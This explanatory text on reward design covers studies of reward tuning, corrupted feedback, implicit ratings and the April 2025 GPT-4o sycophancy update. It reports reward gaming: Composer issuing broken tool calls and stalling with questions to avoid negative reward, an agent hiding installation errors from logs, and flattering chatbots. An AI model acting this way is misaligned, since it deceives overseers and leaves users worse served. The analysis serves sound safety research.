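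Knox and colleagues suspected that trial-and-error reward design was common well beyond driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92 percent had used trial and error to design their latest reward. They then observed 30 people with research experience or advanced training in the field as they designed rewards this way.

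The task was a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at any step unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The participants knew the true goal, and rewarding the agent just for not being hungry would have worked.

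Nearly all participants (97 percent) added hints anyway. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each submitted reward. For 53 percent of the rewards, that policy fell short of the best possible result on the true goal in at least one placement of food and water. Most of these rewards worked in easy layouts and failed in hard ones. Of all participants, 83 percent wrote a reward that was valid with food and water in neighbouring corners, but only 47 percent wrote one that was also valid with them in opposite corners.

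The usual cause was judging each situation separately. One participant assigned a reward of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 to being both, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, because they considered thirst worse than hunger. The ranking is reasonable, but the best policy under this reward was to drink forever. Rewards add up over time, and the agent could collect 0.3 at nearly every step by staying at the water, while walking to the food risked getting thirsty on the way. 83 percent of participants weighed situations in this way, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards would accumulate.

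Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward suits one algorithm or group of settings and does badly with others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68 percent) had rejected an earlier reward that clearly beat their final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. "Clearly" meant a difference of 20,000 over 5,000 training episodes, or four steps out of 200 per episode, so some of these cases may be mild. In one of the severe cases, a participant gave up a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm for one that scored 1,031.

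A larger computer experiment supports this finding. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.04 to 0.12). With one reward, agents avoided hunger for about 47 steps per episode when the discount factor was 0.8, but only 6 when it was 0.99. An engineer who changes such a setting after release may therefore need to change the reward too.

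The study covers one toy task, and most of the participants were students. Still, the task was easier than designing a reward for a live system, because it had only four numbers to choose and a goal that everyone agreed on.

Language models now do some of this tuning. A model writes a reward as code, trains an agent on it, looks at the results and revises the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared such methods on simulated robots and found that later rounds mostly adjust the weights. Automating this process does not provide a better way to judge the results. In two tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, but the robots flailed, and the two human raters judged all nine policies unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that made the robot hop backwards or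 rock in place, and these scored about as well. In another task, a robot scratching a patient's itch scored highly even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A person or model judging the robot from video would have had trouble seeing that force.

### SWIM's reward, term by term

The reward that Feit and colleagues used for SWIM, the simulated website, is a good place to apply these lessons, because they published the formula for each of its three terms:

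| Term | Weight | Value in each interval |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 4 | 0.5 if x ≤ 0.02 |
| | | 0.5 − (x − 0.02)/0.98 if x is between 0.02 and 1 |
| | | −0.5 − (x − 1)/20 if x ≥ 1 |
| Revenue | 2 | τ · a · (d · R_O + (1 − d) · R_M) |
| Cost | 1 | −τ · c · s |

Here x is the average latency, apparently in seconds, and τ is the time between decisions. The average arrival rate of requests is a, the dimmer setting is d, and the rewards for a request with and without optional content are R_O and R_M. The site runs s servers, each at cost c.

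Feit and colleagues chose the weights 4, 2 and 1 by experiment. They mainly wanted to prevent any term from dominating so much that the others stopped affecting decisions, because XRL-DINE, their dashboard for explaining the agent's choices, shows trade-offs between terms. Their second aim was to stay close to SWIM's original utility function. The weights are sensible for that research, but they do not measure how much revenue an actual site owner would give up for faster pages.

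The reward also includes a penalty of 0.1 for every action that changes the system. The penalty partly represents something real, the computing effort of making a change, and partly serves as shaping, by nudging the agent towards a steadier policy. It isn't potential-based, because adding a server and removing it again incurs two penalties that the agent never gets back. How much the penalty matters depends on how slow the site is. Within the satisfaction term, 0.1 corresponds to about a tenth of a second of latency when x is between 0.02 and 1, but to two seconds when x is above 1.

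That difference arises because the slope of the satisfaction formula changes at x = 1. Up to that point, the term falls by about 1.02 per second of latency. Beyond it, the term falls by 0.05 per second, about 20 times more slowly. Going from 1 second to 21 seconds therefore lowers the term by about as much as going from 0.02 seconds to 1 second.

An agent can gain from this by making latency uneven. Two intervals with x = 1 score −0.5 each, or −1.0 together. If one interval has x = 0.02 and the other has x = 1.98, they score 0.5 and −0.549, or about −0.05 together. Average latency is 1 second in both cases, but the uneven version scores 0.95 more, or 3.8 more after weighting. An agent running an overloaded site could therefore raise its reward by letting some intervals become very slow to make others fast. A designer might defend the bend by arguing that visitors who have waited several seconds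 have already given up. In that case, whether the uneven version is better for visitors depends on when they give up, which the formula doesn't include.

The revenue term has a different gap because it multiplies the reward per request by the number of requests that arrive, whether or not the site serves them. If the site is so overloaded that half of its visitors never see a page, the term still counts revenue from all of them, and turning up the dimmer raises that figure. Only the satisfaction term discourages this, and once latency has passed 1 second, each further second takes just 0.2 off the weighted total, so the two gaps reinforce each other when the site is overloaded.

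Both gaps follow from the formulas, but nobody observed them in an agent's behaviour. In the episode that Feit and colleagues describe in most detail, the agent turned the dimmer down in response to rising traffic, as an owner would probably want.

Other researchers handle unserved requests differently. *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (2026) also calculates SWIM's revenue from the dimmer setting, but measures the share of requests that time out as a separate goal. *Addressing Tactic Volatility in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Evolved Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar web application that earns its reward only when average response time meets a target and is penalized otherwise. Under that rule, an overloaded site can't earn full revenue by showing more recommendations.

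### A bike-sharing reward

Weights can also be so far apart that one term hardly matters. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) tried out EARL, their library of explanation methods, on an agent they trained to move bikes between five stations in a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme. At each step the agent chooses how many bikes to move, up to ten, and which stations to move them from and to. The reward is −100 for each shortage and −0.01 for each bike moved.

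These numbers penalize one shortage as much as moving 10,000 bikes. Moving the maximum of ten bikes incurs a penalty of 0.1, so it raises the expected reward if it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a shortage. The penalty can break a tie between two plans that prevent shortages equally well, but it will almost never stop the agent from moving bikes for a slim chance of preventing a shortage. Such a policy could be very expensive for an operator who pays for drivers and fuel.

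The reward also has no term for riders who cannot return a bike because the station is full, although the agent observes failed returns and two of the five stations receive more bikes than they rent out. In this simulation the omission may do little harm, since moving bikes from crowded stations to empty ones helps with both problems. Gajcin and colleagues report that the trained agent mostly did this. They did not assess whether it moved more bikes than an operator would want.

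### Checking a reward and correcting it

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looked for a full method of validating driving rewards and found only the eight checks by Knox and colleagues, some of which it described as hard to carry out. It is right to ask whether a reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour, but driving is too complex for anyone to answer that by hand.

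To calculate the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a person compares recorded runs, known as trajectories, such as two drives, and says which are better. The coefficient measures how well the person's order agrees with the order of the runs' total rewards. A designer can calculate it before training and adjust the reward's weights to raise it.

Researchers have tried this kind of check with people who design rewards. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), practitioners chose between rewards for Hungry Thirsty on behalf of someone else, with different types of assistance. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants tuned a reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and the researchers compared those who had the coefficient with a control group. The human judgements in that study came from one expert, an author of the paper, who compared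 148 pairs of video clips. A website or a bike-sharing scheme, by contrast, has many stakeholders who may rank the same runs differently.

The score also depends on which runs people compare. It would reveal the bend in SWIM's satisfaction term only if they compared an evenly slow run with an uneven one. A high score on clips of old policies is weak evidence about a new policy.

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, assumes that the written reward is probably wrong outside the conditions its designer had in mind. The system treats the reward as evidence about the true goal and tries to infer that goal. If a designer has tested a reward only with food and water in neighbouring corners, many different goals would have led to the same choice of reward, so in a new layout the system should remain unsure which goal the designer meant. Booth and colleagues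 regard their results as support for this approach because many experts wrote rewards that were valid in some layouts but not in others. Their study shows that the assumption about designers is realistic, but it did not test whether the inference recovers the right goal.

Two related methods change the designer's task. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets people write a separate reward for each environment instead of finding one set of weights that works everywhere, and compares this with designing for all environments at once. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) looks for environments where the current reward would encourage the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer, who then revises the reward. Fourteen robotics experts tried this on simplified driving tasks. There was no true reward to compare the results with, so the researchers counted violations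 such as collisions and leaving the road. This is a reasonable substitute, but it can only catch failures that someone thought to list.

### Weights outlast the conditions that produced them

When a team adjusts reward weights until the agent's behaviour looks right, it fits them to the traffic, prices and users of that period. In a system that learns at runtime, the same weights can be expected to produce a different trade-off when those conditions change.

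In SWIM's formulas, the revenue term grows with the number of requests, but the satisfaction term depends only on average latency. Suppose that at normal traffic, turning up the dimmer adds 1 to the weighted revenue term. While latency is under 1 second, weighted satisfaction falls by about 4.1 per second of added latency, so the extra revenue offsets about a quarter of a second of delay. At double the traffic, the same change adds 2 and offsets about half a second, even though twice as many visitors have to wait. With enough traffic, revenue will therefore influence the reward more than satisfaction does, although Feit and colleagues gave satisfaction the largest weight so that it would have the most influence.

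In the closest experimental test, Booth and colleagues found that moving the food and water further apart was enough to invalidate rewards that had worked before. This supports the prediction, although changing the layout of a grid world is much simpler than the changes a live product goes through. Training time is another condition that differs. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer with the final reward than they did while tuning it, and an agent that learns online keeps training for as long as it runs. In the Riverraid experiment by Pan and colleagues, longer training was enough to turn a helpful proxy into a harmful one.

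Some of these errors are avoidable. Multiplying SWIM's satisfaction term by the number of requests would keep its balance with revenue steady as traffic changes. More generally, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money. The bike-sharing team would then have to estimate the cost of a lost rental and the cost of moving a bike, and could update either estimate when fares or wages changed. If the team instead chose a weight because the resulting behaviour looked right, it would have no such estimates to update and could only tune the weight again.

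## Feedback that is missing, discarded or late

In a live system, a reward formula can use an event only if software detects it, the data pipeline keeps it, and the record arrives in time for an update. If failures go missing more often than successes do, a learner can raise its reward by failing in ways that leave no record.

### When the recorded reward is wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put this problem in mathematical form. In their model, each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), but the agent observes

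R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

where the corruption function Cₛ describes what happens to the reward on its way to the agent. In most states it changes nothing. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there whatever the true reward is. Random noise would matter less because it averages out over time, while the shower gives the same wrong answer on every visit.

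Everitt and colleagues proved that no learner can cope with corrupted rewards unless something limits the corruption. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1. For every possible world, there is another in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r, but a different corruption function produces the same observed rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and whatever true reward it gains in one it loses in the other. A learner's regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy would. Every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner.

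Even strong assumptions about the environment may not prevent high regret. Everitt and colleagues also compared two agents in easy environments, where only a few states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. One agent maximises observed reward, and the other treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. In the worst case, both have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, that is 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. Each agent settles in the state that looks best and can't discover its mistake, because it learns about a state's reward only while it is there.

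Learning becomes possible when the agent can check a state's reward from another state, for example through a supervisor's careful evaluation of an earlier situation. Suppose at most q states distort what the agent observes while it is in them. The agent can then learn the true reward if it can check each state from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. In the second case, correct observations always outnumber wrong ones, so a majority vote gives the true reward. Everitt and colleagues also found that quantilisation, choosing at random among the high-scoring options, can limit the damage when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

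These results predict that a system that learns from its users will drift towards any action whose bad outcomes go unrecorded. More training on the same records won't correct this drift. Someone has to check the outcomes in a way that the action doesn't affect.

### Two exploits in Composer

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported retraining Composer on users' responses as often as every five hours. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (word fragments) from sessions with the current version. Each update needs a large batch of sessions because users' responses are a noisy signal.

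Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The same loop also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad rewards. Composer acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples never received a negative reward. Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered this. They fixed it by keeping these examples and scoring them as negative.

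Dropping malformed records is sensible when the errors are accidental, but here the learner controlled which records were malformed. Composer didn't alter the pipeline, so this was specification gaming rather than tampering, although the gap was in the data handling, not the reward formula.

Cursor doesn't publish its reward values, but made-up ones can show the incentive. Suppose a successful attempt gets a reward of 1, a failed one gets −1, and the chance of success is p. The average reward for an attempt is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A broken call causes the example to be dropped, which counts as 0, so breaking the call gives a higher average reward than an attempt whenever p is below one half. If a broken call gets −1 instead, an attempt is never worse than breaking the call, and the incentive disappears.

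Now suppose Composer succeeds 80 percent of the time on half of its tasks and 20 percent of the time on the other half:

| | Attempts every task | Breaks the call on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per task | 0 | 0.3 |
| Success rate on recorded tasks | 50% | 80% |
| Success rate on all tasks | 50% | 40% |

Someone looking only at the recorded tasks would see a big improvement while users were getting less done.

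Cursor's Tab feature also gets zero reward when it shows no suggestion, but this is deliberate. A programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, whereas Composer's user has asked for something and not received it.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward comes from the edits it makes, and it gets no penalty for code it hasn't written. Jackson and colleagues report that, because of a quirk in the reward function, this incentive never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. They caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour, but they don't describe the change.

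Clarifying questions are harder to deal with than broken calls because they are sometimes the right response. With the made-up numbers, a score of −1 for every question would stop the evasion, but it would also discourage Composer from asking about ambiguous requests. With a score of −0.4, asking would be the higher-scoring choice only when p is below 0.3.

Scoring a question by its outcome would be more precise. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1, and the user's answer raises the chance of a good edit from 0.3 to 0.8. Asking first then scores 0.6 on average, while editing straight away scores −0.4. A question that doesn't improve the edit would not raise the average. This only works if the pipeline also keeps the sessions that users abandon after being asked.

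Cursor already does something similar in simulated training. Composer summarizes its progress on long tasks, and according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the final reward applies to these summaries as well as the actions. Training therefore discourages summaries that lose important information. Cursor also tests how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it leaves the code alone when a user only asks a question.

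### What a dropped example does to an update

Broken calls never earned a positive reward, so it may seem odd that they became more common. In a policy gradient method, each example contributes

(R − b) × ∇ log π(a|s)

to the update. The last part is the change in the network's weights that would make action a more likely in situation s. R is the reward, and b is a baseline, usually an average reward, which the algorithm subtracts to reduce noise. A dropped example contributes nothing.

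Suppose there is no baseline and p is 0.2. Attempts earn −0.6 on average, so each update makes them less likely. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely. If these are the only two options, a standard policy that currently breaks the call with probability e moves towards breaking it at a rate proportional to e(1 − e)(1 − 2p). This rate is about 25 times higher when e is 0.5 than when it is 0.01, so an exploit like this could stay rare for many updates and then spread quickly.

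With a baseline b, dropping an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of b. If b is the average reward over all recorded tasks, a broken call counts as an average result. With an average of 0.2, the model gains by evading any task where its chance of success p is below 0.6, instead of 0.5. As the model improves and the average rises, it starts to gain by evading tasks that it used to attempt.

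In a simulator, the algorithm can instead use the average reward from several attempts at the same task as the baseline. If that average leaves out the dropped attempts, the remaining rewards average to zero once the baseline is subtracted. Training then no longer directly encourages evasion, but it doesn't discourage it either.

The closest experiment to the broken-call exploit used this kind of baseline. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a language model on maths problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer. Answers that hit the limit had no final result to grade. In one run, this happened to about 40 percent of answers at the start. The researchers compared three ways of handling them:

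| Treatment of cut-off answers | Share cut off | Accuracy of finished answers | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as failures | Fell | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Drop them, but count them in the baseline | In between | Fell sharply at first | Rose |
| Drop them completely | Rose steadily | Rose | Fell |

The Skywork researchers regard the last result as a form of reward hacking. They explain that overall accuracy on a problem equals the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that do. Scoring cut-off answers as failures trains the model to improve both, while dropping them trains only the accuracy of finished answers. Dropping them didn't help with longer limits either. At 32,000 tokens, where answers usually finish, all three models were equally accurate. The researchers decided to keep scoring cut-off answers as failures.

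This supports the prediction that unrecorded failures become more common, but it doesn't show the selective evasion that Cursor saw, because the researchers did not test whether the model ran over the limit mainly on problems it was likely to get wrong.

Dropping some examples can be useful. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that coding models' answers lengthened faster during training when more of the cut-off answers were dropped. Dropping all of them made performance rise quickly and then fall. The best final performance came from dropping a random portion of the cut-off answers while keeping any that had become repetitive. The longer answers were partly a benefit, because Li and colleagues wanted to encourage longer solutions. In small trials for Composer 2, Cursor found no benefit from dropping overlong attempts and kept them.

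Tan and colleagues designed their test environment for deployed agents to prevent this kind of exploit. Missing or invalid work scores 0, the lowest score on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Composer example, where the scale runs from −1 to 1, a score of 0 is better than the average result on a hard task.

### Silence is not disapproval

Users often give no feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of users who leave ratings such as a thumbs-up at only 1 to 3 percent. Developers therefore use implicit feedback, which is what users do anyway, such as copying an answer.

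An answer that nobody copies is hard to interpret. The Continue experiment that RLinf described counts an answer as rejected if the user does not react within ten seconds. But people often do nothing with an answer they are happy with, and some kinds of answer prompt more reactions than others. The resulting distortion is called selection bias.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models whether a user copies an answer as Y = Y* × T. Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, and T is 1 if the user is inclined to act. The user copies the answer (Y = 1) only if both are 1. For example, suppose users like 80 percent of a chatbot's factual answers and 80 percent of its conversational replies, but copy 90 percent of the factual answers they like and only 5 percent of the conversational replies they like.

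| | Factual answers | Conversational replies |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 80% | 80% |
| Copied | 72% | 4% |
| Liked, among those not copied | 29% | 79% |

A reward model that predicts copying would score the factual answers 18 times as high as the small talk, although users like both equally. Training a chatbot on it would reward answering small talk with something worth copying. Assuming that the same share of uncopied answers is good for both kinds wouldn't solve the problem, since the right share is 29 percent for factual answers and 79 percent for small talk.

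Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to estimate how likely the user is to like an answer and another to estimate how likely the user is to act. For each uncopied answer, it uses both estimates to calculate the chance that the user liked it anyway. If that chance is 79 percent, the answer counts as 79 percent of a liked example and 21 percent of a disliked one. A copied answer counts fully as liked. The method then updates both models and repeats. Wang and colleagues proved that if these chances are correct, the training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective they would use if they knew everyone's true preferences.

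They tested it on three datasets of labelled answers, hiding most of the labels to imitate implicit feedback. The table gives R², which measures how much of the variation in the true labels a model's predictions explain:

| Dataset | Silence counts as dislike | Best alternative method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

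Most of ImplicitRM's gain comes from not treating silence as dislike. Several older methods also correct for silence, and some of them have a lower average absolute error than ImplicitRM on two of the three datasets. The correction matters most when few satisfied users react. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the naive approach was about 0.65 when 10 percent of satisfied users reacted and 0.10 when 90 percent did.

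Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models to refuse harmful requests. On HarmBench, a collection of such requests, one model scored 0.93 for safety when trained with ImplicitRM and 0.84 when trained with the naive reward model, as judged by another language model. The training lasted only 20 steps, so the result provides little evidence of how well the reward would work under longer optimisation.

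The method assumes that a user who copies an answer approves of it, though a programmer might copy faulty code to show a colleague what went wrong. It also assumes that people who like a given answer are no more likely to act than people who don't.

The most demanding assumption is that the estimated chances are correct, because copying data reveals only the product of the two probabilities. A copy rate of 4 percent could mean that 80 percent of users liked a reply and 5 percent were inclined to act, or that 5 percent liked it and 80 percent were inclined to act. The experiments were not a hard test of this assumption, since the simulated users' inclination to act depended on whether they liked a reply, not on the kind of reply. A team using the method on a real product would need some direct evidence of what users think, such as ratings from a random sample.

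To find more informative behaviour, Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers reading chatbot answers and used webcams to estimate where they were looking. With this data, a model correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred in 64 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent from the text alone. But the mouse follows the eyes closely on longer answers, which people have to scroll through, and only weakly on short ones. A reward based on mouse movements could therefore favour answers that need scrolling.

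### Feedback that arrives late

Most Composer sessions are short, and Jackson and colleagues report that feedback on an edit arrives within an hour. Some harm takes much longer to appear. For example, an edit may contain a bug that shows up only when a customer enters an unusual date. If that happens after 30 days, Composer, with a five-hour update cycle, may have gone through 144 updates by then, and Tab, with a two-hour cycle, could have gone through 360.

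During that time, training favours whatever looks good early. Suppose programmers keep 90 percent of one style of edit after an hour but only 60 percent after 30 days. For another style, the figures are 85 and 80 percent. A reward based on the first hour would favour the worse style in each of those updates.

Late evidence describes the behaviour of a much older version of the system. The basic policy gradient calculation doesn't apply to it, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on another version's data raises the risk of over-optimising. If the team therefore leaves late evidence out, it is again discarding failures, in this case those that take longest to appear.

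Cursor's "Keep Rate" measures how much of the agent's code remains after fixed intervals. A longer interval catches more slow failures but delays the signal further. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will be judging a finished result.

Delay can also distort a choice between a quick fix and a slow one. When traffic jumps on a website like the one SWIM simulates, turning down the dimmer, which controls optional content, helps immediately. A new server has to boot first, and until it does, the site pays for it while pages stay slow. Suppose turning down the dimmer earns a reward of 3 at every step, while adding a server earns −1 for two steps and 5 at every later step. The server's total reward overtakes the dimmer's only after six steps.

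Reinforcement learning can handle this delay if the discount factor is high enough. With γ at 0.9, adding a server has a discounted return of 38.6, and turning down the dimmer has a return of 30. With γ at 0.5, the returns are 1 and 6, so the agent would always cut content. The two returns are equal when γ is about 0.82. The agent also needs to observe that a server is booting. If it observes only traffic and response times, it may learn that adding servers has no effect. Engineers can fix both problems, but changing the discount factor does not help when a bug report never reaches the training data.

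### Cursor's argument for learning from live users

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so an attempted hack works like a bug report. This argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, in which case raising it must make the model better.

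If that condition held, there would be nothing to exploit, and both of Composer's exploits arose because it didn't. Users' displeasure helps only if it reaches the reward or someone at the company. A user whose task ended in a broken tool call was probably annoyed, but Cursor's pipeline discarded the example, along with any sign of annoyance. In the other case, users' reactions to the extra questions evidently didn't lower the reward enough to stop Composer from asking them, and Cursor caught the problem through monitoring.

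Simulated training is also less vulnerable to reward hacking than the argument implies. In May 2026, Cursor reported that Composer 2.5 had found workarounds in simulated tasks that asked it to rebuild deleted features. In one task, it recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor caught both using AI agents as monitoring tools. While training Composer 2, the team also noticed the model writing long passages of reasoning in code comments and doing everything through the terminal. The team sometimes added new rewards to correct such habits. In both settings, finding the problems depended on monitoring more than the score.

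One clear advantage of live training is that it gives the model no fake environment to recognise. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, explained that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment and try out tricks to earn more reward there. A model trained on real sessions can still learn tricks that work in the real environment, such as the broken calls.

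The A/B results are encouraging but inconclusive, because both exploits could improve the same measures. If the model avoids risky edits, a larger share of the edits it does make will probably stay in the codebase. Counts of dissatisfied follow-ups would miss users who gave up and fixed the code by hand. A better test would be the share of all requests that end in working code, provided it includes sessions that the pipeline drops or users abandon.

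## User ratings as a reward

Cursor has to infer from programmers' behaviour whether Composer helped them, whereas a chatbot's maker can ask users directly by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Ratings involve less guesswork, but they measure whether the user approved of an answer, and the intended goal is usually to benefit the user. A chatbot trained on ratings can learn to win approval without benefiting the user.

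The best-known example is sycophancy, where a chatbot flatters people or agrees with them regardless of merit. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look better without giving better answers. When ratings are the reward, this is specification gaming rather than tampering, because the rating button works properly and users rate sincerely.

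### Why people approve of answers that don't help them

Someone who asks a chatbot whether their business plan is sound can't easily judge the reply, because they don't already know the answer. They may rate it within seconds, long before the business succeeds or fails. They would probably also rather hear that the plan is good. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) lists these weaknesses of user feedback and adds that some people may deliberately reward harmful answers.

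They also argue that users' ratings are easier to exploit than those of the paid annotators who traditionally grade chatbots. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will grade it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But a user's messages reveal a good deal about them, so the model can learn what works on that kind of person.

### Looking good to someone who can't see everything

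*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when human evaluators see only part of what an AI system did. In its model, each run of the system has a true return, G. The evaluator sees only some observations from each run, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and favours whichever run has the higher expected return under that belief, written G_obs. Standard training methods assume that the evaluator saw everything, so they treat G_obs as if it were G. With enough feedback, these methods favour the policy with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs, even if its average true return, J, is lower than another policy's.

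In one example, an agent installs software and a human reads the log. The agent can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log has no entry for a package, the human can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation.

Some made-up numbers show the incentive. Suppose a successful installation is worth 3, skipping the package 0, and a failure with a visible error −1. A hidden failure is worth −3, because the user doesn't know to fix it. Half of all installations fail, and the user thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a missing entry means a hidden failure rather than a skipped package. The user therefore values a missing entry at 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3, which is better than the −1 for a visible error.

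| Policy | How good it looks | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.35 | 0 |
| Skip the package | −0.3 | 0 |

Hiding errors looks best when the human thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below one third. When Lang and colleagues ran their version of this example, the agent switched to honest logging exactly where their formula predicted.

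A human who is too suspicious can also teach the agent to report its work in unwanted detail. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no entry in the log, but the agent can print a long report that the human would rather not read. If the human assumes that a missing entry means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to print the report every time. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

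They proved that one of these two problems must occur whenever feedback leads training to the wrong policy. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the human overestimates a policy's return, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose no policy maximizes both the true return J and the apparent return J_obs. Switching from the policy with the highest J to the one with the highest J_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so E⁺ − E⁻ must rise. Either the human overestimates more than before, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the human underestimates less while the true return falls, which they call overjustification.

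Trainers can partly correct for this if they know what the human believes. In four small tests with simulated humans, a method that took those beliefs into account found the best policy three times, and the standard method never did. But beliefs differ from person to person, and sometimes the feedback lacks the necessary information. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so no number of ratings can show how much the human minds the suppression.

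Chatbots now search the web and operate software out of the user's sight, which is close to the situation in these examples. Sycophancy fits the theory less well. False praise does make people overestimate their business plans, but the theory also assumes that people would prefer the better result if they could see everything. Some people may enjoy flattery even when they recognise it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

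In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The fullest explanation is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI periodically trained a new version of ChatGPT, tested it and released it to everyone, so users' ratings could affect only later versions. This feedback loop was much slower than Cursor's.

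For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The update also included fresher data and changed how the model used memory, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also made it worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

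Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.5 points above a flattering one. If one change gives the flattering answer an extra point, the honest answer still scores higher. If two changes each do so, the flattering answer scores half a point higher, and training then makes flattery increasingly common.

OpenAI's checks before the launch gave conflicting results:

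| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions | Generally good, including those for behaviour |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it. The company had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update with good metrics. It released the update and later described that decision as wrong.

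The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even subtle updates. These changes concern testing and release. On the reward itself, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but OpenAI did not promise to stop training on ratings.

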